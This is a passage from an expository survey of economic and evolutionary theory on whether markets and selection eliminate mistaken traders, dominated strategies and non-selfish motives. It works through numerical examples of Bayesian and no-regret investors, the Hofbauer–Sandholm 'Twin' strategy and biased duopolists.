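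One theorem in this analysis gave a condition that was supposed to guarantee that a trader vanishes when traders both learn and differ in patience, but Massari (2013) constructed a counterexample in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* The coin result does not depend on that theorem, because its traders have fixed beliefs.

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compared Bayesians with the no-regret algorithms that computer scientists study. An investor's regret is the gap between her log wealth and that of someone who had used the best fixed division of money from the start, chosen with hindsight. Under a no-regret algorithm, this gap grows more slowly than time, so the average regret per period goes to zero, without any assumption that a particular model is true. Computer scientists had usually counted an average regret of zero in the long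 run as success.

Learning the truth may not be enough for an investor to survive in a competitive market. Easley and colleagues show that the log of two investors' relative wealth changes by exactly the difference in their regrets. An investor survives only if her regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount. Suppose one investor in the coin market considers only the values 0.5 and 0.6, while another starts with every value between 0 and 1 and learns from the tosses. The first soon becomes almost certain of 0.6, so her expected regret stays bounded. The second investor's estimate also approaches 0.6, but his regret grows with the log of time. Over long periods, his wealth relative to hers shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses, so it falls about tenfold whenever the number of tosses rises a hundredfold and eventually approaches zero.

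The first investor's advantage depends on having the right value on her list. If she had considered only 0.5 and 0.7, she would have settled on 0.5, which has slightly lower relative entropy, and kept losing 0.020 per toss until the second investor drove her out. Easley and colleagues show that a Bayesian whose list omits the truth vanishes against any no-regret learner, however small the error. Tiny random errors in updating her beliefs also make her vanish, even if they average out to zero.

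These results assume that the probabilities never change and that investors ignore any effect their decisions have on prices. Easley and colleagues also propose ways to make Bayesians less fragile. One is to keep some weight on every model, so that the investor can return to it if conditions change. Another is to run a no-regret algorithm in the background and switch to it if the Bayesian falls too far behind.

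### When some bets are impossible

A trader with accurate beliefs can take money from a mistaken one only if they can bet on what they disagree about. Suppose a market offers claims on whether it rains tomorrow, but not on how heavily. One trader knows most rain is light, while another thinks nearly all of it is heavy. If they agree on the chance of rain and the amount doesn't affect their incomes, they trade identically, and the market does not favor either one.

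Coury and Sciubba generalize this example. When there are fewer independent securities than possible events, many different beliefs are consistent with the same behavior. Any trader who survives could therefore have held some wrong beliefs and still survived. A defender of market selection could reply that such errors are harmless because they don't change what the trader does.

Coury and Sciubba's second result answers this objection. They construct an economy in which a trader who is wrong and less patient than her well-informed rival survives, and in which prices would change if she learned the truth. Her wrong beliefs can offset her impatience. Suppose the only security is a bond, and a trader with logarithmic utility will earn either $1 or $2 next year with equal probability. If her discount factor is 0.90 and she thinks the chance of the low income is 58.3 percent, she is as willing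 to save as someone with the same income, correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95. Others could bet against her pessimism if there were a full set of claims, but they cannot do so with only a bond. The construction proves that such traders can survive, but it doesn't show that they are common.

Traders can also gain from wrong beliefs when markets are incomplete. In an example from Blume and Easley, an overly optimistic trader saves too much and therefore comes to dominate the market.

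Completing the market would not necessarily make people better off. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) points out that the usual claim that complete markets are Pareto optimal rests on judging each trader's prospects by her own beliefs. Suppose two people with logarithmic utility bet on a fair coin, one believing that heads has a 60 percent chance and the other 40 percent. Each ends up with 0.6 units of consumption if their favored side comes up and 0.4 if it doesn't. Both are satisfied with the bet beforehand, but by the true probabilities, both would be better off with 0.5 for certain. The paper also proves that when traders are equally patient, an allocation that is optimal by the true probabilities never lets anyone's consumption approach zero unless it gave that person nothing from the start. The process that eliminates mistaken traders is therefore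 inefficient by this standard, and limits on borrowing or trading could improve on it. Whether a given limit does so depends on the true probabilities, which regulators do not know either.

### Growing economies and other preferences

The survival index is based on the assumption that total consumption has an upper limit. In a growing economy, survival also depends on a trader's attitude to risk. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, finds that the less risk-averse trader survives in such an economy, other things equal.

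Suppose A and B are equally patient and total consumption grows by 2 percent per toss. When A's consumption rises by 1 percent, her marginal utility falls by 3 percent, while B's falls by only 1 percent. Growth lowers each trader's survival index by the growth rate times this percentage, which is 0.06 for A and 0.02 for B. The difference of 0.04 is larger than A's advantage of 0.020 from correct beliefs, so B ends up with almost all consumption. A's consumption still grows by about 1.3 percent per toss, but her share of the total goes to zero because she wants to enjoy some of the future growth early.

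In standard models, one number determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how much she dislikes uneven consumption over time. Recursive preferences, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed, separate the two. An optimist can then be wary of risk but quite willing to postpone consumption. If she expects high returns, she may save enough to make up for her losses on bets.

Borovicka (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, analyzed an economy with two types of traders, one with less accurate beliefs than the other. For broad ranges of plausible parameters, the less accurate type either dominates or survives alongside the other. This happens when risk aversion is greater than the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people postpone consumption in return for a higher yield.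 In standard models, these two quantities are always equal. In some cases, according to the 2011 version of the paper, either type can come to dominate, and luck determines which.

### Surviving and moving prices

Friedman inferred that speculators who lose money have no lasting effect on prices. Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield challenged this inference in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2006). In their model, people care only about what they consume on a final date. Irrational traders can still significantly affect prices after their share of wealth has become negligible, because they may bet heavily on extreme outcomes, and a stock's value depends partly on those outcomes.

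A trader with little wealth can still distort prices, as a simpler market shows. Its traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, so their beliefs affect prices in proportion to their wealth. Suppose the true probability of a crash is 0.1 percent, but a trader with 5 percent of the wealth thinks it is 2 percent. If everyone else is right, a claim that pays $1 in a crash costs about 0.195 cents, nearly double its correct price of 0.1 cents. The distortion fades in this market as the trader loses money, but Kogan and his colleagues showed that it can persist under their assumptions.

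Consumers can also survive without affecting prices in the long run. *Survival with Ambiguity* (Guerdijkova and Sciubba, 2012) shows this for consumers who dislike not knowing the probabilities they face, when total consumption carries no risk. These consumers insure themselves fully against what they do not know and then behave like people with correct beliefs.

Prices can even become accurate while the market eliminates the traders whose beliefs were right. Massari's preliminary draft *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!* (2014) finds cases of this in a market with infinitely many traders. An economist who cares only about prices could accept that result, but it means accurate prices are not evidence that the surviving traders know the truth.

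### Rational agents who fail together

In *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, Kuhle (2015) argues that rational agents can die out because they all make the same choice. His example is a harbor with two ferries, one well maintained and the other leaking. All the rational passengers board the well-maintained ferry, while irrational passengers board either one. If the well-maintained ferry is the one that sinks, no rational passenger survives, but some irrational ones do.

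In each period of Kuhle's model, entrepreneurs choose between two technologies, A and B. Only one succeeds, and everyone who chose the other fails. A succeeds with a probability above one half. Rational entrepreneurs always choose A. Other types choose A with some fixed probability, and each entrepreneur decides independently.

Suppose A succeeds 90 percent of the time. The chance that the rational group lasts 50 periods is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. An entrepreneur who chooses A only 90 percent of the time is less likely to survive any one period (82 percent against 90), but some of her type will have chosen whichever technology succeeds.

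This result depends on each type having infinitely many members. In 50 periods with five failures of A, only about one in 11 million of these mixed entrepreneurs would survive. In an industry of a few thousand firms, both groups would almost certainly be gone. The argument is more plausible if successful firms multiply between shocks. In that case, the type that eventually dominates chooses A 90 percent of the time, matching the true probability. Traders with correct beliefs won in the coin market for the same reason, since a trader with logarithmic utility splits each stake between heads and tails in proportion to their probabilities. That trader can hedge on her own, but each of Kuhle's entrepreneurs has to put everything into one technology.

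Kuhle anticipates this reply and offers a version in which investors can diversify. Rational investors who want the best chance of avoiding a catastrophic loss all buy the same market portfolio, and a deep enough slump ruins them all, while some investors who picked a single stock at random survive. This market has no safe asset, though, and investors who could keep part of their money in one would be less exposed to the slump. In both versions, choosing rationally still improves an individual's odds, but anyone who studied the survivors of a rare shock would find only people who had chosen badly and been lucky.

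### A 2026 model of coexistence

In October 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, offered another explanation for why poor traders persist. The model uses the replicator dynamic, in which a type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. If disciplined traders make up a share x of the market, the payoffs are

disciplined traders: a + b(1 − x) − k_R

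heuristic traders: c + dx − k_N

The terms a and c are baseline payoffs, and k_R and k_N are costs such as research and fees. When b is positive, disciplined traders profit from the mispricing that heuristic traders cause. When d is positive, heuristic traders benefit from disciplined ones, who make trading easier and keep prices closer to fundamental values.

Zhang's main example sets a, b and c to 1, d to 0.6, the cost of disciplined trading (k_R) to 0.4 and the cost of heuristic trading (k_N) to 0. When disciplined traders are rare, they earn more than heuristic traders, so their share of the market grows. This leaves less mispricing to exploit, and the two groups' payoffs become equal when disciplined traders make up 37.5 percent of the market. Halving the cost of disciplined trading to 0.2 would raise this share to 50 percent. Heuristic traders would disappear only if disciplined trading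 became cheaper than heuristic trading by at least 0.6. Zhang infers that algorithmic and AI-based trading, which lowers the cost of discipline, need not drive out heuristic traders.

If each type instead makes conditions worse for the other, coexistence becomes unstable. With b at −1, d at −0.6 and the two costs swapped, disciplined traders take over if their initial share is above 37.5 percent and disappear if it is below. Zhang suggests that crowding among algorithms that use similar data and models could push a market into this state.

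Zhang assumes these payoffs instead of deriving them from trades and prices, and does not test them against data. The types can coexist because payoffs are assumed to depend on each type's share. In the coin market, prices cancel out when comparing two traders' wealth, so B loses an average of 0.020 per toss to an equally patient A whether traders like B own 1 percent of the market or 99 percent. Trading costs and illiquidity could make real markets work more like Zhang's model. Researchers could test this by measuring whether heuristic traders' losses relative to disciplined traders shrink as disciplined traders become more common.

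## Can a strictly dominated strategy survive selection?

Zhang's heuristic traders survive because they earn more than disciplined traders in some market conditions. A strictly dominated strategy never has this advantage, because some other single strategy earns more whatever everyone else does. Suppose two mills sell identical flour and one always charges more. A bakery that buys from the more expensive mill would earn more by switching, whatever its rivals do.

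Avoiding strictly dominated strategies is about the least one can ask of a rational agent. Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain by being the only one to switch strategies, requires more, because each person's choice has to suit what the others actually do. The baker can reject the more expensive mill without knowing anything about other bakers. Theorists began to study whether selection eliminates dominated strategies partly because it does not always lead to Nash equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, cite proofs from 1996 and 2003 that no reasonable model of evolution leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

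### Why the replicator dynamic eliminates dominated strategies

Consider a large population in which each agent uses one strategy. The population state is the list of shares, with x_i the share using strategy i. The payoff F_i is what strategy i earns in that state, and F̄ is the population's average payoff. The replicator dynamic, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978, is

dx_i/dt = x_i × (F_i − F̄)

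If 20 percent of agents use a strategy that earns 0.5 more than average, its share is growing at 10 percentage points per unit of time. The equation also describes firms that reinvest all their profit, if F_i is profit per dollar of capital and x_i is a share of total capital. It also appears in the theory of learning algorithms.

To compare two strategies, subtract one percentage growth rate from the other. The average payoff cancels, leaving

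d/dt log(x_i / x_j) = F_i − F_j

If strategy i always earns d less than strategy j, the ratio of i's share to j's at time t is its starting value times e^(−dt). Since j's share cannot exceed one, i's share approaches zero. With d at 0.1, the ratio falls to a hundredth of its starting value in about 46 units of time. The result holds even if the mix of strategies in the population never stabilizes, because the ratio's rate of decline depends only on the difference between the two payoffs.

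Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that strictly dominated strategies die out under the replicator dynamic. Building on work by John Nachbar, Samuelson and Zhang extended the result in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games* (1992) to every dynamic in which strategies with higher payoffs have higher percentage growth rates.

### Strategies that only a mixture beats

A mixture of strategies can dominate a strategy that no single strategy dominates. Suppose farmers can choose among three crops. Each farm that plants crop A becomes one farm after a dry year and three after a wet year. With crop B, it becomes three after a dry year and one after a wet year. With crop C, it becomes 1.9 farms every year. A farm that planted half of each field with A and half with B would become two farms every year, so this mixture dominates C.

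If wet and dry years alternate, though, farms using A or B triple every two years, while farms using C multiply by 1.9 × 1.9, or 3.61, so C takes over. Farms that planted the mixture would multiply by 4 and displace all the others, but none in this population does.

Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, found a case in which the population generates its own fluctuations. Three strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a fourth is never the best reply to any population. As the swings grow, most agents end up using the same strategy, and few use the one that would beat it. The average payoff is then lower than the fourth strategy's payoff, so the fourth strategy spreads. It vanishes if agents can also inherit mixtures of strategies.

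The surviving strategy in the example is dominated only by a mixture of strategies, as Viossat (2011) explains in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, so it is not strictly dominated in the sense used here. Its survival also depends on separate generations, since the continuous-time replicator dynamic eliminates such strategies too. When a single strategy dominates another, the worse one disappears even with separate generations, because each generation multiplies the ratio of its share to the better one's by the ratio of their payoffs, which is below one.

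Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, identified a condition that guarantees the elimination of a strictly dominated strategy, even if only a mixture of other strategies dominates it. In the simplest case, each equal increase in payoff must add at least as much to a strategy's growth rate as the previous one did. If extra payoff adds less and less growth, a steady, mediocre strategy can outgrow several volatile ones, as crop C did. They also showed that the condition is essentially necessary when growth rates depend only on current payoffs.

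### A slightly worse copy of scissors

Under the replicator dynamic, a strategy spreads only from its existing users. One can read it as a model of imitation, in which an agent meets another at random and, if the other earns more, copies her with a probability proportional to the difference. But people sometimes adopt a practice that they have not seen anyone use. Hofbauer and Sandholm allowed for this by considering any dynamic that meets four conditions:

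- Continuity: small changes in payoffs or shares cause only small changes in how the population moves.
- Positive correlation: whenever the population is moving, growth rates are positively correlated with payoffs.
- Nash stationarity: the population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium.
- Innovation: away from equilibrium, if an unused strategy is a best reply, some agents start using it.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) proved that a strictly dominated strategy can survive under any evolutionary dynamic that meets four conditions. The dynamic must respond continuously to payoffs and to the population's current mix of strategies, tend to shift the population toward better-paying strategies, rest only at Nash equilibria, and bring in unused strategies when they are best replies. For every such dynamic, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points.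 The replicator dynamic eliminates strictly dominated strategies, but it fails the last two conditions because a population that plays only rock never starts playing paper. Another standard model, in which agents who reconsider always switch to the current best reply, also eliminates them. It fails continuity because a tiny change in payoffs can send all of those agents to a different strategy.

The simplest example starts with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's score by more than a win raises it, say −2 for a loss, 1 for a win and 0 for a tie. The only equilibrium has a third of the population playing each strategy, but it is unstable. If rock becomes slightly more common, its users tie more often, and a tie is better than the average of a win and a loss. Rock therefore scores above average, and paper scores higher still. The population moves away from equal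 shares and ends up circling them forever.

Next, add a strategy called Twin that is identical to Scissors. Agents have no reason to prefer either, so the two shares converge. The population still circles the equilibrium, where Scissors and Twin would together have a third of the agents. Twin's share therefore repeatedly rises above one-sixth.

Finally, subtract a small penalty d from everything Twin earns:

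| Payoff to | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors or Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Twin | −2 − d | 1 − d | −d |

Scissors now strictly dominates Twin. But by continuity, a small enough penalty shifts the cycle only slightly. For two families of dynamics, Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that more than one-sixth of the population plays Twin infinitely often. With less symmetrical payoffs, that threshold can be any number below one-half.

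### How Twin keeps its users

The Smith dynamic, which M. J. Smith proposed in 1984 in a study of traffic, belongs to these families. Agents consider every strategy, whether or not others use it, and switch to better ones at a rate proportional to the gain. If the penalty is 0.3 and the population is 20 percent Rock, 60 percent Paper, 18 percent Scissors and 2 percent Twin, Rock earns −1.0, Paper −0.2, Scissors 0.2 and Twin −0.1.

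Scissors is the best choice, but Rock and Paper players would also gain by switching to Twin. Twin's share grows at

0.20 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1 − 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.234 per unit of time

The first two terms represent agents arriving from Rock and Paper, and the last represents agents leaving for Scissors. The share of Scissors grows at 0.486. More agents are joining Scissors, but Twin is growing faster relative to its size, at 11.7 times its current share per unit of time, compared with 2.7 for Scissors. Under the replicator dynamic, Twin's percentage growth rate would always be lower than that of Scissors.

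Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics*, attribute the survival of dominated strategies to this advantage for rare strategies. If agents can discover a strategy without meeting its users, a strategy with very few users can still attract new ones steadily. Twin loses ground to Scissors when Twin is common, but regains it after becoming rare.

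Twin survives only while the population's mix of strategies keeps changing. If the population settled at equal shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors, all three would earn the same and Twin would earn less, so nobody would have a reason to switch to Twin and its remaining users would leave. While the population cycles, users of Rock or Paper regularly earn less than they would with Twin, which gives them a reason to switch to it.

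Hofbauer and Sandholm calculated numerically how large the penalty can be in this game. They compared the Smith dynamic with one in which agents, whatever their own payoffs, adopt strategies that earn more than the population average.

| Share that Twin keeps reaching | Largest penalty, comparing with the average | Largest penalty, comparing with one's own payoff (Smith) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.14 | 0.31 |
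| 5 percent | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 1 percent | 0.22 | 0.66 |

The payoffs for winning and losing differ by 3, so under the Smith dynamic a strategy can give up about a tenth of that difference in every encounter and still regularly attract 10 percent of the population. It is harder for Twin to attract agents who compare its payoff with the average, because Twin may earn more than a losing agent without earning more than the average.

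### How special is the example?

The proof for all dynamics that meet the four conditions uses an unusual game whose payoffs push the population outward near the equilibrium and inward far from it, so the population circles in the ring between these regions. The theorem guarantees only that the dominated strategy's share stays above some positive level, which could be tiny, and it does not specify how much lower that strategy's payoff can be. Hofbauer and Sandholm chose this game because it makes the population cycle under every such dynamic, and they expect similar results in ordinary games.

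The elimination results are also fragile. In one of Hofbauer and Sandholm's simulations, agents play a game close to ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1.1 for a loss. They follow the replicator's imitation rule with a weight of nine-tenths and Smith's rule with a weight of one-tenth. Twin, a copy of Scissors with a slightly lower payoff, survives. Under pure imitation, the ratio of Scissors to an exact copy never changes, so even a small penalty steadily reduces the copy's relative share. Even with a small weight, Smith's rule pulls the two shares together, which can offset a small penalty.

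But many games do reach equilibrium. In congestion games, such as drivers choosing routes, this happens under any dynamic with positive correlation, so a dominated route would eventually lose its traffic. Blume and Easley's markets of firms cycled forever only when people wanted goods in nearly fixed proportions. Even then, the inefficient firms that displaced efficient ones were not strictly dominated, because they earned more in some periods.

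### Survival through imitation

Mertikopoulos and Viossat showed that dominated strategies can survive even if agents only copy one another. The standard theorem assumes that an agent meets one other person at random and then decides whether to copy her. Suppose he instead meets five people, of whom one uses strategy 1, two use strategy 2 and two use strategy 3. If he is equally likely to consider each of the three strategies, he considers strategy 1 with probability one-third, even though only one-fifth of the people he met use it. This favors rare strategies in the same way that direct discovery does.

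In another of their models, a dominated strategy survives without a cycle. One strategy always earns 10 and the other always earns 8. An agent who meets someone using his own strategy learns little, so he tries once more to meet someone using the other. If he meets one, he switches with a probability proportional to what the other strategy earns.

Suppose two-thirds of agents use the better strategy. Each has a 5/9 chance of meeting a user of the worse one within two tries, while users of the worse strategy have an 8/9 chance of meeting a user of the better one. The flows between the strategies are proportional to

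- from better to worse: 2/3 × 5/9 × 8 = 80/27
- from worse to better: 1/3 × 8/9 × 10 = 80/27

These are equal, so a third of the population keeps using a strategy that always earns 20 percent less. If agents could try more than twice, the share would be larger.

This model is less convincing than the cycle, because its agents never compare a new strategy's payoff with their current one and often switch to something worse. Mertikopoulos and Viossat acknowledge this problem, so their main theorem covers agents who do compare payoffs. Among those agents, a dominated strategy again survives only if the population never settles.

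Conformity can have an even larger effect. If agents consider whichever strategy is most common among the people they meet, a slightly dominated strategy that starts out much more common than the others can spread to nearly the whole population. Alchian's managers, who followed convention because it excused failure, might keep an inferior accounting practice in use this way.

The original theorem applies more reliably when strategies spread because their users grow. Mertikopoulos and Viossat point out that the replicator dynamic began as a model of natural selection and only later became a model of imitation. A dominated routine should therefore disappear from an industry where firms never change their routines and reinvest profits at the same rate. If firms mainly copy one another, whether it disappears depends on how they choose whom to copy.

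### Wouldn't people notice?

Hofbauer and Sandholm accept that anyone who recognizes a dominated strategy will stop using it, whatever their usual rule of thumb, but they don't think recognition should be taken for granted. In a complicated game with many participants, agents may not know what every strategy would earn in every situation, or be able to make all the comparisons needed. People are also most likely to rely on rules of thumb in these games.

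*Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2015) describes a version of rock-paper-scissors from French playgrounds with a fourth option, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. The well never does worse than rock and sometimes does better, yet by Viossat's account children still play rock often. His third-year university students typically don't see the problem with playing rock until they write out the payoffs. The evidence is anecdotal, and rock is only weakly dominated, since it does as well as the well against paper and scissors.

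People notice more easily that one strategy is worse when they can compare the two under the same conditions. The baker can put two invoices for identical flour side by side, but someone choosing between Scissors and Twin sees results that range from about −2 to 1 depending on the opponent. With opponents split equally among rock, paper and scissors, that person would need roughly 140 rounds with each strategy to distinguish a penalty of 0.3 from luck with reasonable confidence.

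Dekel and Scotchmer considered a population in which some agents choose the best reply to the previous generation, while others inherit a strategy that is never a best reply. The optimizers did not drive the others out, and shortening the time between generations did not change this result.

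## When does selection favor motives other than maximizing one's own payoff?

Unlike a strictly dominated strategy, a motive that looks unprofitable can pay off, because other people may change their behavior once they know about it. Suppose a manufacturer holds a patent. If a neighbor copies the product, she gains $10,000 and he loses $20,000. Suing her would recover nothing and would cost him another $5,000 and her $15,000. If he cares only about money, he won't sue, and a neighbor who knows this will copy the product. If she knows that he enjoys revenge, she won't copy it. He then has no reason to sue, and he ends up $20,000 richer than if he cared only about money.

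Thomas Schelling discussed the value of such commitments in 1960, and in 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to study how these commitments evolve, called indirect evolution. Agents choose according to their preferences, but selection acts only on the resulting material payoffs, so the manufacturer's pleasure in revenge has no direct effect on selection. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth 1995) uses this approach to explain why people retaliate even when it is too late to prevent the harm.

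### A bias that changes what a rival does

Two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 − q1 − q2, where q1 and q2 are their outputs. A profit maximizer that expects its rival to make q2 units will make (12 − q2)/2. Two such firms each make 4 units and earn 16.

Now suppose firm 1 acts as if each unit earned 3 more than it does, so it makes (15 − q2)/2 units. If firm 2 knows this, it expects firm 1 to produce a lot and cuts its own output. Firm 1 makes 6 units and firm 2 makes 3. The price falls to 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9.

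Firm 1's owner could get the same output from managers who are not deluded by paying them according to profit plus a bonus of 3 for each unit sold. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd analyzed contracts of this kind in 1987. Firm 1 could earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5 if firm 2 kept making 3 units, but firm 2 would make more than 3 units if firm 1's managers chose their output that way.

If firm 1 has a bias of t and firm 2 has none, firm 1 earns

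16 + 4t/3 − 2t²/9

Firm 1's profit is highest at t = 3, and any bias between 0 and 6 earns it more than no bias. With a bias of 0.3, firm 1 would lose only about 0.02 if firm 2 kept making 4 units. But firm 2 cuts its output to 3.9, so firm 1 gains 0.38.

Firm 2 can also become biased. When its rival has a bias of u, a firm's most profitable bias is 3 − u/4, so both firms' biases settle at 2.4.

| Bias of firm 1 | Bias of firm 2 | Outputs | Profits |
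|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 |
| 0 | 2.4 | 3.2 and 5.6 | 10.24 and 17.92 |

Selection favors the bias even though both firms earn less than two unbiased firms would. If only one firm gave up its bias, its profit would fall from 11.52 to 10.24. The bias benefits customers by lowering the price from 4 to 2.4.

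Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, proved that a population can reach such an outcome from almost any starting point. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, every bias in some range is present at the start, and the types that earn more on average grow faster. The proof treats each bias as a strategy and extends Samuelson and Zhang's result on dominated strategies. If biases range from 0 to 6, the best reply to any of them lies between 1.5 and 3, so selection eliminates every bias outside those limits. The best reply to any remaining bias lies between 2.25 and about 2.63, and the range keeps narrowing until only 2.4 is left. The proposition assumes that the two products differ, but the same steps work for identical ones.

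### When the bias makes everyone richer

The same optimism can help both sides if each benefits from the other's effort. Suppose two business partners each earn (12 + half the partner's effort − own effort) × own effort. Partners who judge this correctly each put in 8 units of effort and earn 64. The formula of Heifetz and colleagues implies that selection leads to people who overrate the return on their effort by about 1.1 per unit. These partners each put in about 8.7 units and earn 66.6.

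Players in the model can also care about each other's payoffs. When each unit of a partner's effort adds 0.4 to the return on one's own, the population settles on people who value a partner's payoff a quarter as much as their own. When a rival's output reduces that return by 0.25 per unit, the population settles on mild spite, with people willing to give up $1 to cost a rival a little over $9. In both cases, the motive that spreads leads the other player to do something that benefits the person who has it. A partner responds to altruism by working harder, and a competitor responds to spite by producing less.

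### Survival by beating a rival

In these models, a firm grows if it earns more than the average in a large population, and it never meets most of the others. Suppose instead that there are only two firms and the one with the lower profit closes. To survive, firm 1 has to maximize the difference between their profits:

(12 − q1 − q2) × (q1 − q2)

The best output is 6, whatever firm 2 does. If both firms reason this way, they make 12 units in total, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

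This is an example of the spite Schaffer described. If both firms start at 4 units and one raises its output to 5, its own profit falls from 16 to 15, but its rival's falls from 16 to 12. Both sell at the same price, so the firm that produces more earns more as long as the price is positive.

Firms can reach the same outcome by imitation alone. In 1997, Fernando Vega-Redondo studied firms that copy the output of whichever firm earned the most and occasionally experiment. Suppose one of two firms makes 5 units and the other copies it, so each earns 10. If one then tries 6, it earns 6 and its rival earns 5, so the rival copies it. Once both make 6, a firm that goes back to 5 raises the price from 0 to 1, but it earns only 5 while its rival earns 6. The imitators therefore end up at the perfectly competitive outcome, where the price equals the cost of making another unit. Two profit maximizers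 that understood their influence on the price would each make 4 units.

Selection favors this kind of spite only if a firm competes for survival with the rivals it harms. Suppose a thousand towns each have two such firms, and outside investors put their money into the most profitable firms in the country. A firm that produces 5 units earns 15 while its neighbor earns 12, but the 1,998 firms in other towns earn 16 each and attract more investment.

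### Two explanations of overconfidence

Albert Kyle and Albert Wang applied the logic of commitment to financial markets in 1997. As Heifetz and colleagues summarize their model, two traders receive different noisy signals about an asset's value. Their orders are large enough to move the price, so an overconfident trader's aggressive trading can lead the other to hold back. Traders in the coin market took prices as given, so their mistakes had no such strategic value.

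Heifetz and colleagues show that their theorem applies to this model too, and that the population converges to overconfidence. They cite evidence that experienced traders may be more overconfident than newcomers. That evidence fits the model, but it also fits Alchian's account of luck, since traders who lasted because of a few good years may come to overrate themselves.

Dominic Johnson and James Fowler proposed another explanation in 2011. In their model, two individuals decide whether to claim a resource without knowing exactly how strong the other is. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins. Overconfidence spreads when the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting.

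This result doesn't require anyone to notice the overconfidence. Suppose the resource is worth 10 and each side loses 2 in a fight. Someone with a 40 percent chance of being stronger gains 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 on average by claiming the resource, even if the other side is certain to fight. Individuals in Johnson and Fowler's model claim only if they believe they are stronger, so an unbiased one wouldn't claim it. Overestimating one's own strength corrects this mistake, but so would weighing the expected gain against the loss from fighting. The model explains why overconfidence could help creatures that follow such a rule, but gives less reason to expect it in a firm that calculates expected profits.

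### How general is the advantage?

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) proved in *What to Maximize If You Must* that, in almost every game of the kind they studied and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals, some amount of the distortion increases the player's actual payoff. Selection in these games will therefore not produce a population of pure payoff maximizers.

The proof separates two effects of a slight bias in player 1:

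change in payoff = (effect of own action × change in own action) + (effect of rival's action × change in rival's action)

The first term is zero because an unbiased player has already chosen the best action, so a tiny move away from it barely lowers the player's payoff. If the rival can see the bias, the second term is zero only by coincidence. In the example with two firms, each extra unit firm 2 makes lowers firm 1's profit by about 4, and each unit of bias in firm 1 reduces firm 2's output by a third. Firm 1 therefore gains 4/3 per unit of bias at first, as in the formula above.

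The theorem does not predict which motive will replace self-interest, or how strong it will be. The helpful amount of a distortion can be negative, so if a little altruism helps in some game, a little spite will usually hurt. The theorem also assumes that players can adjust their actions by small amounts. A firm choosing between two sites for a factory may pick the same one with or without a slight bias, so its rival has nothing to respond to. Games that repeat forever often have so many equilibria that the method gives no clear prediction.

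A bias is also useless when nobody else's decisions matter. Heifetz and colleagues consider people who sometimes face a rival and sometimes face only nature, as a farmer does when deciding how deeply to plow. With the numbers used here, the bias settles at 1.26 instead of 2.4 if half of all decisions involve no rival, and at 0.26 if nine-tenths do.

### What if nobody can see the motive?

Firm 2 cut its output because it knew about firm 1's bias. If it had believed firm 1 was an ordinary profit maximizer, it would have kept making 4 units. Firm 1 would then have made 5.5 units and earned 13.75, which is less than the 16 it would have earned without the bias, so a rare hidden bias disappears in a large population of such pairs.

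Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya established a general version of this objection in 2001 and developed it further with Eddie Dekel in 2007. When nobody can observe preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. People's behavior is then consistent with self-interest, at least in the situations that actually arise.

Motives other than self-interest can still survive selection. In the patent example, suppose the neighbor cannot tell which manufacturers are vengeful but knows that a share p of them are. She expects to gain $10,000 − $15,000 × p from copying, so she copies if p is below two-thirds. Vengeful manufacturers then lose $25,000 while the others lose $20,000, and selection reduces the vengeful share. But if p starts above two-thirds, nobody copies the product and nobody sues, so both kinds of manufacturer earn the same and selection has no effect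 on vengefulness.

The objection also doesn't undermine Schaffer's argument. When firm 1 makes 5.5 units against an unsuspecting rival, it earns 13.75 and the rival earns 10. If the less profitable firm has to close, firm 1 survives even though no one has learned its motives.

Heifetz and colleagues reply that rivals may only need to observe behavior. Suppose each firm chooses its preferred output every month, given what the other produced the month before. In the first month, firm 1's hidden bias reduces its profit to 13.75. In the second, firm 2 responds to the extra output by cutting its own to 3.25, and firm 1 earns about 17.9. The outputs then approach 6 for firm 1 and 3 for firm 2, as they would if firm 2 had known about the bias from the start.

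This reply is convincing for firms that face each other for years, but it makes the bias less necessary. An unbiased firm that understood how its rival reacts could do equally well by choosing to make 6 units every month and earning 18. The bias is still an advantage over maximizers that take the rival's output as fixed.

### Motives that are partly visible or easy to fake

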